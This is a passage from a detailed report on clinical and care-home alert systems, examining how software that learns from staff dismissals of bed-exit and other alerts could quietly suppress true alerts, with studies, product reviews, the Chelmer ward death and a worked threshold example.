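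Five of those studies also looked for harm from medication, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more of it. In one, there were 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Part of this link may come from the review process, because a reviewer who sees that a drug combination is dangerous is likely to call the override inappropriate and the event potentially harmful. Even so, the result is good reason to treat the wrong labels as a possible risk to patients.

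Most overrides may still be reasonable, even for alerts that sound alarming. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) covers 38,409 warnings about very severe interactions at a teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. About half of all the warnings concerned one combination of two types of blood thinner. Frequent dismissals of an alert like that are a good reason for a clinician to review the rule, but a poor reason for software to change it unsupervised.

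### Treating dismissals as false alerts

Researchers have sometimes used override rates in place of false-alert rates. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012, *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*) built software that flags unusual treatment decisions, such as a missing drug order. Fifteen physicians reviewed 222 of its alerts, and the share they found useful ranged from 25% for the weakest alerts to 66% for the strongest. To compare this with existing drug-safety systems, the team assumed that those systems' override rates, 49% to 96%, "closely approximate false alert rates". But they acknowledged that staff who are tired of alerts may override important ones too.

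A system's override rate can closely match its false-alert rate even when staff dismiss many appropriate alerts. In the Seoul sample, physicians overrode 92.9% of alerts and reviewers judged 92.7% inappropriate, yet the overrides included 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts. Matching totals may be good enough for comparing two systems, but software that learns from each dismissal needs the individual labels to be right.

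Some current work blurs the related distinction between false alerts and non-actionable ones. *Veritas-RPM* (2026) describes software that suppresses false alerts from patients monitored at home and correctly handled 83.7% of false positives in simulated cases. The paper cites false positive rates of 74% to 99% and concludes that the overwhelming majority of alerts are non-actionable. That follows, but an alert can be non-actionable without being false, and many are. The software does not learn from dismissals, but a designer who trained a similar system on them would be mixing sensor errors with real events that staff were already handling.

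Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, make the best case for learning from overrides, and they do it by rejecting the idea that an override simply means a bad alert. They consider overrides of treatment recommendations one of the richest sources of information available to clinical AI, provided that the system works out why each one happened. They distinguish five causes:

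- **Context:** the clinician knows something about the patient that the system does not.
- **Judgement:** the clinician has the same information and disagrees.
- **Workflow:** the clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools.
- **Protocol:** a local rule takes precedence.
- **Capability:** the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

Singh and colleagues let only disagreements of judgement directly change the system's estimate of how good a recommendation is, and discard workflow overrides as noise. If 35 of 50 primary care clinicians decline to start a recommended heart failure drug because they have little experience with it, a simple learning system would rate the drug a poor choice and stop suggesting it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias, and would counter it by giving more weight to clinicians who appear skilled in that area of medicine.

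The clinicians do not state which cause applies, so the system has to infer it from patterns in their behaviour. Singh and colleagues have published the framework but not yet any tests of its predictions. They designed it for chronic illness, where the same clinicians make similar decisions for months and the system can later check how patients fared. Singh and colleagues describe acute alerts, by contrast, as one-off choices with little context and no follow-up. A bed-exit alert at night fits that description closely, so their argument lends little support to learning from its resets.

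### Why the errors do not average out

A learning system can tolerate some wrong labels. If nurses pressed the wrong button on one alert in twenty, purely at random, the errors would make true and false alerts harder to tell apart, but more data would make the difference clearer. Wrong labels become a problem when the chance of one depends on who is on duty, how busy they are or whose alert it is.

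Suppose a care home gets 100 bed-exit alerts on day shifts and 100 on night shifts, and 10 of each are true. Fewer staff work at night, so they answer fewer alerts.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 10 | 10 |
| False alerts | 90 | 90 |
| True alerts that staff answer | 9 | 4 |
| False alerts that staff answer | 9 | 4 |
| All alerts that staff dismiss | 82 | 92 |

A system that counts answered alerts as true would estimate that 18% of day alerts and 8% of night alerts are true. The real share is 10% on both shifts. More data would not close the gap. The standard error of the day shift's dismissal rate is about 4 percentage points with 100 alerts and about 0.4 points with 10,000, so more alerts would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong estimate.

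Giving the system the shift for each alert would not solve this either, because the log would look the same if night alerts really were false more often and staff had noticed. To tell the two explanations apart, somebody has to find out what happened to the people whose alerts staff dismissed.

Large studies of prescribing show that dismissals vary in this way. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (2020) covers 102,887 alerts in an emergency department, where trainee doctors overrode 64% of alerts and the most senior doctors overrode 56%. The difference remained after adjustment for the doctors' specialty and the patients' condition. Doctors also overrode 69% of alerts for the least severely ill patients and 57% for the most severely ill. This second difference may well reflect good judgement, but a learning system cannot distinguish differences that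 reflect good judgement from those that don't.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York who had received about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, although both groups accepted fewer than 1%. A system trained mainly on one profession's responses could therefore have quite different labels from a system trained on the other's.

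However, Ancker and colleagues found no effect of workload itself, measured by patients and visits per year. They also found no sign that clinicians responded less to newly introduced reminders over time. Yearly totals are too crude to show much about a nurse with two patients in trouble at once. The Melbourne nurses described that situation in interviews, but the interviews provided no counts. The evidence that dismissals vary with the number and repetition of alerts is therefore stronger than the evidence that they vary with workload.

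Some residents set off far more repeated alerts than others. A resident who gets up 15 times a night may trigger 15 true alerts, and staff may correctly decide that none of them needs a visit. The log then contains more dismissals for this resident than for anyone else, and a system that sets a separate threshold for each person would become least sensitive to the resident who gets up most often. If staff fitted the sensor because this resident was likely to fall, the labels would be worst for the person a missed alert could harm most.

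Habits that a whole ward shares are even harder to detect, because there is no disagreement between colleagues to reveal them. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their own method strengthens any bias shared by the clinicians it gives the most weight.

### The alert on Chelmer ward

A death on a ward in Essex shows that resetting an alert can mean very little. The ward used Oxevision, which monitors patients in single bedrooms with an infrared-sensitive camera and software. Oxehealth's *Contactless patient monitoring and digital rounding designed for behavioral health* describes alerts that each unit can configure for patients leaving bed, lingering at the door or staying in the bathroom. Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust (EPUT) sets out the local rules in its *Standard Operating Procedure for the use of the Oxehealth Oxevision* (2022). The system gives a warning when a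 patient enters the bathroom and an alert after three minutes. The camera does not show the bathroom, so staff have to go and look. They may reset an alert only after checking the patient in person.

Many people spend more than three minutes in a bathroom, so most of these alerts are probably accurate but don't signal a problem. Staff could reset them without looking and rarely cause harm.

Morgan-Rose Hart was 18 and detained on Chelmer, a psychiatric ward in Harlow. Hayes (2023), the coroner, describes the events of 6 July 2022 in *Morgan-Rose Hart*. Staff last checked Hart in person at 14:06. At 15:31 her time in the bathroom triggered an alert, and somebody reset it. Staff tried several times to take her vital signs through Oxevision while the screen showed that she was in the bathroom, but nobody went to see her. They found her unresponsive at 16:20, about 50 minutes after the alert,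 and she died six days later. The inquest jury concluded that neglect contributed to her death.

The trust could not establish who had reset the alert. Staff borrowed each other's security passes, and the trust had no accurate record of who held which pass. Staff had also falsified observation records. CCTV footage showed that several entries made after 14:06 could not be correct.

Hayes does not report that Oxevision learned from this reset or any other. The system raised the alert as intended, and the failure was in what people did next. But the case combines several of the problems above. The alert was true and urgent, and somebody dismissed it without the required check. Anyone who tried to verify the reset against the written observations would have found entries suggesting that staff were checking on her. Only the CCTV, a record that the staff on duty did not write, contradicted those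 entries.

Routine reports may not show whether staff checked on the patient before resetting an alert. The monthly Oxevision reports published by ELFT (2026), an NHS trust in east London, define an alert reset as a reset on an Oxehealth device and measure how long it took. The definitions don't mention why staff reset the alert or whether anyone visited the patient. Measured by time alone, a nurse who resets an alert from the office looks faster than one who walks to the room first. According to EPUT's procedure, Oxevision can issue a notice when a second person enters an occupied bedroom, so it may already collect some evidence of whether anyone visited.

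The 2021 death of Elise Sebastian, a 16-year-old patient of the same trust, raised the same questions as Hart's. BBC News' *Trust admits 'possible' misuse of monitoring system* (2025) describes the inquest. Sebastian was supposed to have one-to-one care, but staff had muted Oxevision and left her alone for 28 minutes. The trust has accepted that it should have made sure staff followed its procedures. The Lampard Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry into more than 2,000 deaths linked to mental health services in Essex, took up the continued use of Oxevision in July 2026 and planned to return to it in October. By July, Oxehealth had renamed itself LIO, as a witness confirmed in the inquiry's *21 July 2026 Transcript* (2026).

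Even the more careful method that Singh and colleagues propose would have had little usable data on Chelmer ward, because it requires knowing which clinician overrode the system and how the patient fared afterwards. The trust knew the patient's outcome but never found out who had dismissed the alert.

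## Which monitoring systems already adjust to staff behaviour?

There is no clear public example of a bed-exit or fall alert product that retrains itself on staff dismissals, but several systems come close. Philips sells monitor software that counts how often nurses silence an alarm, and a New York health system has tested software that withholds reminders its clinicians tend to ignore. A care-home system resets residents' alerts overnight without waiting for staff. These systems differ mainly in whether a person checks a change before it affects the next alert.

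### Counting silences and prompting a nurse

Philips' Alarm Advisor runs on intensive care monitors. If a patient's heart rate stays around 125 and the upper limit is 120, the alarm sounds, a nurse silences it, and it sounds again a few minutes later. After a set number of silences, a window on the bedside screen points out the repetition. The nurse can change the limit there or close the window. The software never changes a limit itself, and it does not apply to high-priority alarms, such as those for an extreme heart rate.

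The prompt window opens only when somebody presses Silence at the bedside, so the person who answers it is next to the patient. Silences from outside the room, including those by colleagues who have not seen the patient, count towards the total but do not open the window.

Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (*Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, 2018) tested alarm customization software in a 56-bed medical intensive care unit. They set its prompt to appear if, within 30 minutes, staff had silenced the same alarm five times or a reading had been beyond its limit more than 20% of the time. They compared the two months before installation with a two-month period that began after staff had had two months to get used to the software.

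| Medium-priority alarm | Alarms per monitored hour, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 1.00 | 0.91 | −9.3% |
| Breathing rate | 1.46 | 1.29 | −11.8% |
| Arterial blood pressure | 5.36 | 4.51 | −15.9% |
| Oxygen saturation | 1.10 | 1.09 | −0.3% (not significant) |

Across all medium- and high-priority alarms, the reduction was only 2.8%, from 6.47 to 6.29 per bed per hour. Philips describes the effect as modest in its 2026 summary of the study, which has the same title. The unit had already lowered its default oxygen limit from 90% to 88% and lengthened the delay before that alarm sounds, which may have left nurses less to improve. The blood pressure result is the largest but among the less certain. Hours of arterial monitoring rose from 1,822 to 3,021 between the two periods, so the second group of patients may have been quite different. The study had no comparison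 unit, and its authors include Philips staff.

Nurses reported a better experience, and the share who had encountered somebody ignoring an important alarm fell from 43.9% to 25.0%. Ruppel and colleagues also reviewed deaths and resuscitations and found no alarm-related harm in either period, although two months is a short time to look for rare events. Five silences may mean that a limit is too tight or that the patient repeatedly has a real problem, and the design relies on the nurse to tell which.

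### Filters trained on experts' labels

Some researchers have kept dismissals out of the training data and asked experts to label the alarms. *Reducing False Alarm Rates for Critical Arrhythmias* (Aboukhalil, Nielsen and colleagues, 2008) describes a filter for alarms about life-threatening heart rhythms. These alarms come from the electrocardiogram (ECG), the heart's electrical trace, which noise on a single channel can easily distort. The filter compares the ECG with blood pressure in an artery, which a separate sensor measures. If the monitor reports that the heart has stopped but the pressure trace still shows regular pulses, the filter suppresses the alarm. For most alarm types, it lets the alarm through when the pressure signal is too poor to judge.

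Two reviewers independently examined each of 8,636 alarms alongside the recordings from before and after it. For 2,234 alarms, about a quarter, the reviewers disagreed or at least one was unsure, so an experienced physician or engineer decided.

The final set contained 5,386 alarms from 447 patients, and 42.7% of the alarms were false. The filter suppressed 59.7% of the false alarms. It suppressed no true alarms of four types, but it suppressed 9.4% of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. Aboukhalil and colleagues therefore suggested leaving that type unfiltered. The remaining false alarms would then equal 22.7% of the original alarm total, compared with 17.2% if the filter covered every type.

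They could weigh that choice because the experts had identified both the true alarms and the false ones. They tuned the filter first to lose as few true alarms as possible, and then to remove as many false ones as they could. A designer who has only a log of dismissals cannot tune a system this way.

Manufacturers also improve their algorithms between versions. *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements* compares a 2012 GE monitor algorithm with a 2003 one on the same stored ECG recordings. The newer version produced 66% fewer false alarms and did no worse at detecting true events. However, the comparison excludes 24 patients who accounted for 81.3% of the false alarms, because their false alarms came from monitor settings or their own heart condition. Twenty of them had pacemakers and unsuitable monitor settings. Correct settings might well have removed more false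 alarms than the better algorithm did.

Expert labels are expensive, which is the main practical argument for using dismissals instead. Schwab, Keller and colleagues (2018), in *Not to Cry Wolf*, tried to reduce the number of labels needed. At ETH Zurich and the city's University Hospital, they collected 13,938 alarms from 14 patients in neurological intensive care, or about 700 per patient per day. Clinical staff marked alarms that they believed came from movement or a technical fault. The team then trained a neural network to separate these from genuine alarms. They also trained it to predict statistical features of the signals that a computer can calculate without human help, such as how closely a waveform resembles itself a moment later. The network learns a good deal about the signals from this second task, so it needs fewer labelled examples to classify alarms.

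The method outperformed several alternatives with only 25, 50 or 100 labelled alarms. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning eliminates false alarms in intensive care*, staff had labelled about 1,800 alarms, and the system removed 77% of false alarms if the researchers accepted an error rate of 5%. The researchers tested it only on past recordings from the days with the most labels. They also proposed showing staff probable faults with lower urgency, which is safer than hiding them.

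If the result holds up elsewhere, saving labelling time is less of a reason to train on dismissals, because a ward could probably find time to check 100 alerts properly. But the Zurich labels identify only faults, so they would not help a system recognise a real bed exit that needs no response.

*Patient-specific learning in real time for adaptive monitoring in critical care* (Zhang and Szolovits, 2008) describes a system that came closer to learning on the ward. Between 2001 and 2003, Zhang sat at the bedside in a children's intensive care unit in Boston with a laptop connected to the monitor. After each event, she asked the nurse or doctor whether it was true and relevant, true but irrelevant, or false. The software built new models for each patient after 30 minutes and after one, two, four and eight hours.

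Two details of the design make it safer than learning from a silence button. Zhang and Szolovits trained the model to alarm for both kinds of true event, including those that needed no action. They also corrected a label if the patient's condition over the next half hour showed it to be wrong, which happened five times in 196 hours. They recorded whether staff silenced an alarm, but did not use this to label it.

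After eight hours of training, the neural networks had an average sensitivity of 96% and a positive predictive value of 79%. The study covered only 11 patients, and few wards could spare an observer to sit beside each bed. The existing monitor was also unusually accurate, with 290 of its 325 alarms requiring an intervention, so the results may not carry over to wards where nearly every alarm is a nuisance.

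### Models trained on what clinicians do

New York University's SmartCDS learns from clinicians' responses and withholds alerts without anyone's approval. Chen, Chokshi and colleagues built it for a reminder that appears in a patient's electronic record when a shingles vaccine is due, and describe it in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (2020). Clinicians ordered the vaccine in response to about 5% of these reminders.

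The training label was whether the clinician interacted with the reminder or ordered the vaccine at that visit. Postponing or overriding the reminder counted as interacting, so a clinician who recorded a patient's refusal counted as responding. Only ignored reminders counted as unwanted. In effect, the model predicts whether a reminder will get a clinician's attention, not whether the patient would benefit.

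Every day, the software adds the previous day's records, retrains, and scores the next day's appointments. It suppresses reminders that score below a threshold, which it recalculates daily, aiming to remove about half of all reminders. The score depends most on the clinician's own history, and clinicians' interaction rates ranged from 0% to 92%. The clinicians who ignore the most reminders would therefore tend to receive the fewest, regardless of what their patients need.

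Chen and colleagues ran the system for six weeks, switching it on and off in alternate weeks. It suppressed 15,425 of 35,315 potential reminders, or 43.7%. Clinicians ordered an average of 326.3 vaccines a week with the system on and 331.3 with it off, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with only three weeks of each, orders varied too much from week to week to rule out a drop of about 10%.

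The trial therefore measured lost benefit only for the clinic population as a whole. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how clinicians would have responded to the suppressed reminders. Their best evidence comes from records of an earlier period, when clinicians saw every reminder. Clinicians ignored all but 15 of the 6,490 reminders that the model ranked in the lowest half.

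Poly, Islam and colleagues, who reviewed the 23 override studies, also built a model that predicts overrides (*Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, 2020). They used 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered warnings at a teaching hospital in Taiwan, mostly for a mismatch between drug and diagnosis, and labelled each by whether the physician accepted or rejected the warning. The best model scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with a sensitivity of 87%. If a positive result means an accepted warning, as the paper's proposal implies, a system using this model would withhold about 13% of the warnings that physicians would have accepted.

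Poly and colleagues tested only the model's predictions. They did not withhold any warnings or check whether the rejected ones were appropriate, so the study did not measure missed benefit. The model's inputs include an identifier for each physician, so it can learn who rejects warnings as well as which warnings are poor. Poly and colleagues would soften the consequences by showing some unwanted warnings passively and emailing each physician a weekly report of all of them. That could work for a prescription, which a physician can still correct a few days later.

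Bed-exit alerts need an immediate response. If SmartCDS suppresses a vaccine reminder, by contrast, the patient is usually no worse off that day, and a clinician can order the vaccine at a later visit. The hospital also records every vaccine order, whether or not a reminder appeared, so it can compare totals. When a care-home resident gets up without an alert and returns safely to bed, staff may never know, and falls are too rare for a six-week comparison to reveal much. The two projects show that software can predict dismissals well, and SmartCDS shows that a hospital can retrain such software daily on live alerts. But they provide almost no evidence that doing the same with bed-exit alerts would be safe. Even for prescribing, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) found that most research on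 AI decision support comes from single sites.

### Resetting a resident's alerts overnight

Teton's care-home system, which monitors residents through sensors in their rooms, changes alert settings automatically, but its published inputs do not include staff dismissals. *Teton AI solution at Móberg* (2026), from the Icelandic health body HSU, reports that one of HSU's nursing homes had begun using Teton by May 2026, but does not mention automatic settings.

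Teton's *Fewer Alarms. More Prevention. Better Outcomes* describes Autopilot, the automatic part of the system. At 3:50 each morning, Autopilot takes a fall-risk prediction for each resident, based on 21 items such as recent falls, walking speed, sleep and breathing rate. The highest-scoring 20% of residents get a High profile with 19 alert rules, and the next 30% get a Medium profile with fewer rules. When a resident's condition improves, the alerts become less sensitive again. Teton says that Autopilot never overrides a manual choice by staff and records every change.

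Each rule works like a separate threshold. One covers a resident who moves to the edge of the bed at night after lying still for over an hour. Teton says this rule caught 35 falls in its data, with 0.97 false alerts per bed per day. A similar rule for residents who had been still for less than an hour caught 42 falls but produced 3.23 false alerts per bed per day. A resident who goes from High to Medium is covered by fewer of the 19 rules, so a movement that raised an alert one night may not raise one the next.

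A recorded fall in the past three months has the largest effect on the score. It adds 1.25 to the log-odds of another fall, which multiplies the odds by about 3.5. If a resident has an estimated 30% chance of falling and the recorded fall then passes the three-month mark, the estimate drops to about 11% overnight, provided nothing else has changed. That could move the resident to a less sensitive profile, although nobody has decided that the resident is safer.

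Staff behaviour can affect this process. If staff have to record a fall for it to count, an unrecorded fall leaves the score too low. The model also rates residents who need a lift to move as lower risk because staff consistently supervise them, so its risk score partly reflects how much help staff usually give. Autopilot does not change manual settings, so a nurse who sets a resident to Low out of frustration with the alerts may reduce that resident's protection until somebody notices.

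The model misses a fair number of residents who later fall. Teton's figures put 53% of future fallers in the High group and 80% in the High and Medium groups combined. The other 20% are in the lower-scoring half of residents, who would get the least sensitive automatic profile.

Teton's *Optimized Alerts* reports results from five departments with 218 residents, 24 to 43 days after launch. Alerts fell by 52%, from 24.6 to 11.7 per covered resident per day, and falls dropped by a further 16%. But the share of residents covered by alerts grew from 50% to 60%, and the newly added residents may need fewer alerts, which would lower the average per covered resident. Averaged over all residents, alerts fell by 43%, from about 12.3 to 7.0 a day.

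The fall result is much weaker. The figures cover between 5,000 and 9,500 resident days. If residents had, say, five falls per 1,000 days, that would be about 26 to 47 falls, and a 16% reduction would mean only four to eight fewer. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Teton also launched Autopilot together with three other features, so the results do not show what the nightly changes achieved.

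### Language models that triage alerts

Researchers have begun testing language models as a final check on alerts. Nahid, Ahad and Inoue (2025), in *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities*, used GPT-4 with video of real lunchtimes at a Japanese dementia care facility, covering 28 residents and four nurses over seven days. They ran the system on the recordings, so it had no effect on anyone's care.

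One monitoring system follows each person's joints on video and predicts when a resident is about to stand. Fixed rules then discard some alerts and delay others. GPT-4 receives a description of each remaining alert, including the resident's care needs and the nurses' positions and workload. It rates the alert's priority and chooses a nurse to receive it. If that nurse does not acknowledge the alert in time, the system sends it to another nurse.

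The average number of alerts per nurse fell by 72.5% compared with a system that alerts all four nurses every time, but sending each alert to just one of the four would cut the average by 75% without suppressing any. The system chose correctly which nurse to alert, or whether to alert nobody, in 98% of cases. The researchers judged these choices against moments in the video when staff had responded to a genuine event, so if staff had overlooked a resident who needed help, alerting nobody would have counted as correct.

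Staffing also affects the alerts directly. The rules discard an alert if no nurse could arrive before the resident stands up, on the grounds that it would only distract staff. But a nurse who arrives too late to prevent a fall can still help a person on the floor. The system also waits longer to send an alert when nurses have more work, and it discards the alert if the wait would be too long. It could therefore suppress more alerts on a day with fewer nurses, even if the residents behaved the same. Nahid and colleagues keep a log of suppressed alerts for later review, and they want future versions to learn continuously from caregivers' feedback.

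All 98 cases in the simulated test of *Veritas-RPM* were false alerts, so the test could not detect a missed emergency. Software that suppressed every alert would have had a perfect score. The design resembles a team of language-model agents, but the tested version made its decisions with fixed rules. The developers plan a further test on 200 real cases.

### What makers do not disclose

Alarm Advisor is fairly easy to scrutinise because the hospital chooses how many silences trigger a prompt and a nurse makes any change. Much less information is public about care products that adjust themselves or receive regular updates.

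Teton is inconsistent about who approves changes. In its FAQ, it says that staff always approve a new risk level with one click and that Autopilot applies only levels they have approved. Elsewhere on the same page, it says that Autopilot applies predicted levels every night without staff having to check any settings. Perhaps Teton counts switching a resident to automatic mode as approval of all later changes, but it does not say so.

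Teton also says that Autopilot takes staff coverage into account, but its description of the 21 inputs does not mention staffing. On a night with few staff, Autopilot might make alerts more sensitive because residents are less well supervised, or less sensitive because nobody is free to respond. Teton does not explain which it intends.

The evidence for the alert rules is incomplete too. Teton says it analysed more than 2,000 falls to create the rules and tested them against more than 2,000 falls. If these are the same falls, the results probably look better than they would on new ones. The rule that detected the most falls caught 42, which would be about 2% of the total, but Teton does not say how many falls each rule could have caught. One version of its product page claims that alarms, coverage, falls and response times all improved, but still has "[TBD]" in place of the number of communities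 where it tried the system.

The biggest gap in what is known is how suppliers use feedback from staff. Teton's *Calm living* promises a "feedback loop" with staff and managers to find improvements, which could mean anything from regular meetings to new training data. The false-alarm marks that nurses make in the Basel radar system's app would be convenient training labels, but it is unclear whether the maker uses them in its updates. A care home that wants to know whether its dismissals affect future alerts would have to ask the supplier what happens to each reset and false-alarm mark, and whether the next update will change that.

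## How could a system learn to suppress true alerts?

No public record describes a bed-exit alert that retrains itself on dismissals, so its behaviour has to be deduced. Such a system could learn to suppress true alerts without any fault if its software scores movements, staff dismiss most alerts, and a rule treats each dismissal as proof that the alert was false.

### The loop

1. The sensor registers a movement, and the software gives it a score. Higher scores mean that the movement looks more like someone leaving bed.
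2. If the score is above a threshold, t, the system sends an alert.
3. Staff answer the alert or dismiss it, and the system stores every dismissal as "false".
4. At the end of the month, the system works out what share of its alerts staff dismissed. If the share is above a target, it raises t slightly.
5. The next month begins with the higher threshold.

Retraining the whole model would have much the same effect. Movements that resemble dismissed ones would get lower scores, so fewer of them would reach an unchanged threshold.

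### Two objectives that look alike

The designer of a bed-exit alert wants few missed events and few false alerts. The system in this loop only has dismissals to work with. Written side by side, the two quantities to minimise are:

- **The designer's total:** (cost of a miss × missed events) + (cost of a false alert × false alerts)
- **The system's total:** dismissed false alerts + dismissed true alerts

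Raising the alert threshold removes false alerts, so staff dismiss fewer alerts. Dismissals are therefore a tempting substitute for a count of false alerts, and a system that uses them may work well at first.

Each real event that passes without an alert adds to the designer's total but not to the system's. If staff would have dismissed the alert, the system's total is lower than it would have been had the system sent it. The system's lowest possible total is zero, which it can reach by never sending an alert.

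A designer can reduce this problem by setting a target for the share of alerts dismissed instead of the number. A true alert that staff answer then counts in the system's favour, because it lowers the share. But this protects true alerts only to the extent that staff answer them.

### A worked example

This invented example returns to the imaginary ward with 20 real attempts to leave bed and 1,000 harmless movements, now counted over a month. The scores of harmless movements follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of real attempts a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t, the monthly numbers are:

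- False alerts = 1,000 × (1 − Φ(t))
- True alerts = 20 × (1 − Φ(t − 2))

Staff dismiss 95% of false alerts. The threshold starts at 1 and goes up by 0.05 after every month in which they dismiss more than 70% of all alerts.

| | Start | End, if staff dismiss no true alerts | End, if staff dismiss half of true alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2.65 |
| False alerts per month | 158.7 | 28.7 | 4.0 |
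| True alerts per month | 16.8 | 10.8 | 5.2 |
| All alerts per month | 175.5 | 39.5 | 9.2 |
| Real attempts without an alert | 3.2 | 9.2 | 14.8 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 54% | 26% |
| Positive predictive value | 10% | 27% | 56% |

In the middle column, staff answer every true alert, yet the system still loses more than a third of its sensitivity. At the start, 90% of alerts are false, so even these staff dismiss 86% of all alerts. Any target dismissal rate below 86% therefore forces the threshold up.

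The threshold stops rising when the number of false alerts for each true one falls to (0.70 − d) ÷ (0.95 − 0.70), where d is the share of true alerts that staff dismiss. If d is 0, the system can keep 2.8 false alerts for each true alert. If d is 0.5, it can keep only 0.8. If d is 0.6, the threshold rises to 3.05 and sensitivity falls to 15%. If staff dismiss 70% of true alerts or more, no threshold meets the target, and the system keeps raising it until it sends almost no alerts.

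Each threshold also implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alert. If one missed attempt is as bad as k false alerts, the designer's total is lowest at t = 1 + ½ ln(50 ÷ k). The starting threshold of 1 is right for a designer who would accept 50 false alerts to avoid one miss. A threshold of 1.90 suits someone who would accept about eight, and 2.65 suits someone who would accept fewer than two, though nobody on the ward chose those numbers.

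The change is also slow. Reaching 2.65 takes 33 monthly steps, and no single step adds more than about 0.4 missed attempts a month. The exact figures depend on the bell curves, but the direction of the change stays the same as long as movements with higher scores are more likely to be real attempts.

### Why the dashboard improves

After those 33 months, a manager would see 95% fewer alerts on the ward. Staff would be answering 30% of alerts, up from 9%. Someone checking the remaining alerts by hand would find that more than half were true, compared with one in ten at the start.

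These figures are correct, but they describe only the alerts that the system sent. The log does not include the 15 real attempts that now pass without an alert each month. Positive predictive value rises almost automatically with the threshold, because movements with higher scores are more likely to be real attempts. It is 56% for the ward that misses three-quarters of attempts and 27% for the ward that misses just under half, so it makes the worse outcome look better. The share of alerts dismissed does not distinguish the two wards, because the rule brings it to about 70% in both.

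*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of nursing technology, advises managers not to rely on a single override rate but to also track whether alerts are actionable and what safety outcomes follow. In the invented ward, only the safety outcomes would reveal the problem.

### What the system never finds out

The log has this gap because staff respond only to alerts the system raised. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe it as past decisions hiding the true outcome in some cases. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives an example from child protection. Unless the person who takes a call decides to open an investigation, the agency does not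 learn what a social worker would have found.

Statisticians can correct for a sample that does not represent everyone, but most of their methods need at least a few labelled cases of every kind. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gets these from disagreement between people. A case that one decision-maker leaves unlabelled might have received a label from another, so comparing the two helps to fill the gap. This could work well with human call handlers, but a threshold removes the disagreement because movements that score below it never trigger an alert, whichever nurse is on duty.

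The system's designer still has to decide how to treat unlabelled movements. If they are left out of the training data, the system learns nothing from them. Counting them as "no event" is worse, because the lack of an alert is then used as evidence that nothing happened.

Medical researchers often make the second choice. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that many models for predicting sepsis and hospital infections treat patients without a test result as healthy. The researchers have a reason for this, since a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the small group that doctors choose to test. In their notation, which *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also uses, the recorded label is the true condition multiplied by whether anyone tested for it:

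recorded label = true condition × tested

Both terms on the right are 1 for yes and 0 for no. A sick patient whom nobody tested therefore gets 1 × 0 = 0, the same label as a healthy one. Chang and colleagues describe how these errors could increase over time. The model underestimates the risk of such patients, doctors who follow the model test fewer of them, and the next set of labels contains even more false zeros. The formula also fits a care home if "fell" replaces the condition and "somebody looked" replaces the test.

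*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes the general form of this cycle. In each round, the training data gain some examples labelled by people and some labelled by the previous version of the model. The invented ward shows how that mix could shift. At the first threshold, staff respond to about 175 movements a month and 845 trigger no alert, or roughly five for each response. At a threshold of 2.65, the ratio is 110 to one. If the system counts the absence of an alert as "no event", almost all of its new training labels then come from its own earlier decisions.

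Selective labels can also make a temporary problem permanent. Suppose the ward was short of staff while the threshold climbed to 2.65, but has since filled its vacancies, and nurses now answer every true alert. They dismiss only about 42% of alerts, well within the target, so a rule that can only raise the threshold leaves it at 2.65. A rule that could also lower the threshold would return it to about 1.90, but only because the share of dismissals had changed, without any data on the attempts the system missed in the meantime.

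### Falls that nobody records

Falls can happen whether or not an alert sounds, so they should correct the system, but only if someone finds out about them and records them.

Toyabe (2015), in *Characteristics of Inpatient Falls not Reported in an Incident Reporting System*, searched three months of notes from a Japanese university hospital and found 164 falls. Staff had filed no incident report for 41 of them (25%). Unwitnessed falls went unreported much more often (32 of 53) than the others (9 of 111). Suppressing an alert would plausibly make a fall more likely to go unwitnessed, because the alert is meant to bring staff to the patient. Toyabe counted only falls that appeared somewhere in the notes, so the study missed patients who got up again and told nobody.

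First falls also went unreported more often (35 of 107) than later falls (6 of 57). If a system predicts each resident's risk from recorded falls, a missing record leaves the estimate too low. A model retrained on the same records would also count that resident as someone who did not fall, which would lower the predicted risk for residents with similar characteristics.

Serious falls are harder to overlook, and only 3 of the 32 falls with an injury in Toyabe's study had no incident report. But HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), from the inspector general of the US health department, compared hospital claims with the resident assessments that homes must submit, and found that American nursing homes had not reported 43% of the falls that seriously injured residents and put them in hospital. Homes with the lowest published fall rates were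 the least likely to have reported these falls, so a low rate often reflected poor reporting.

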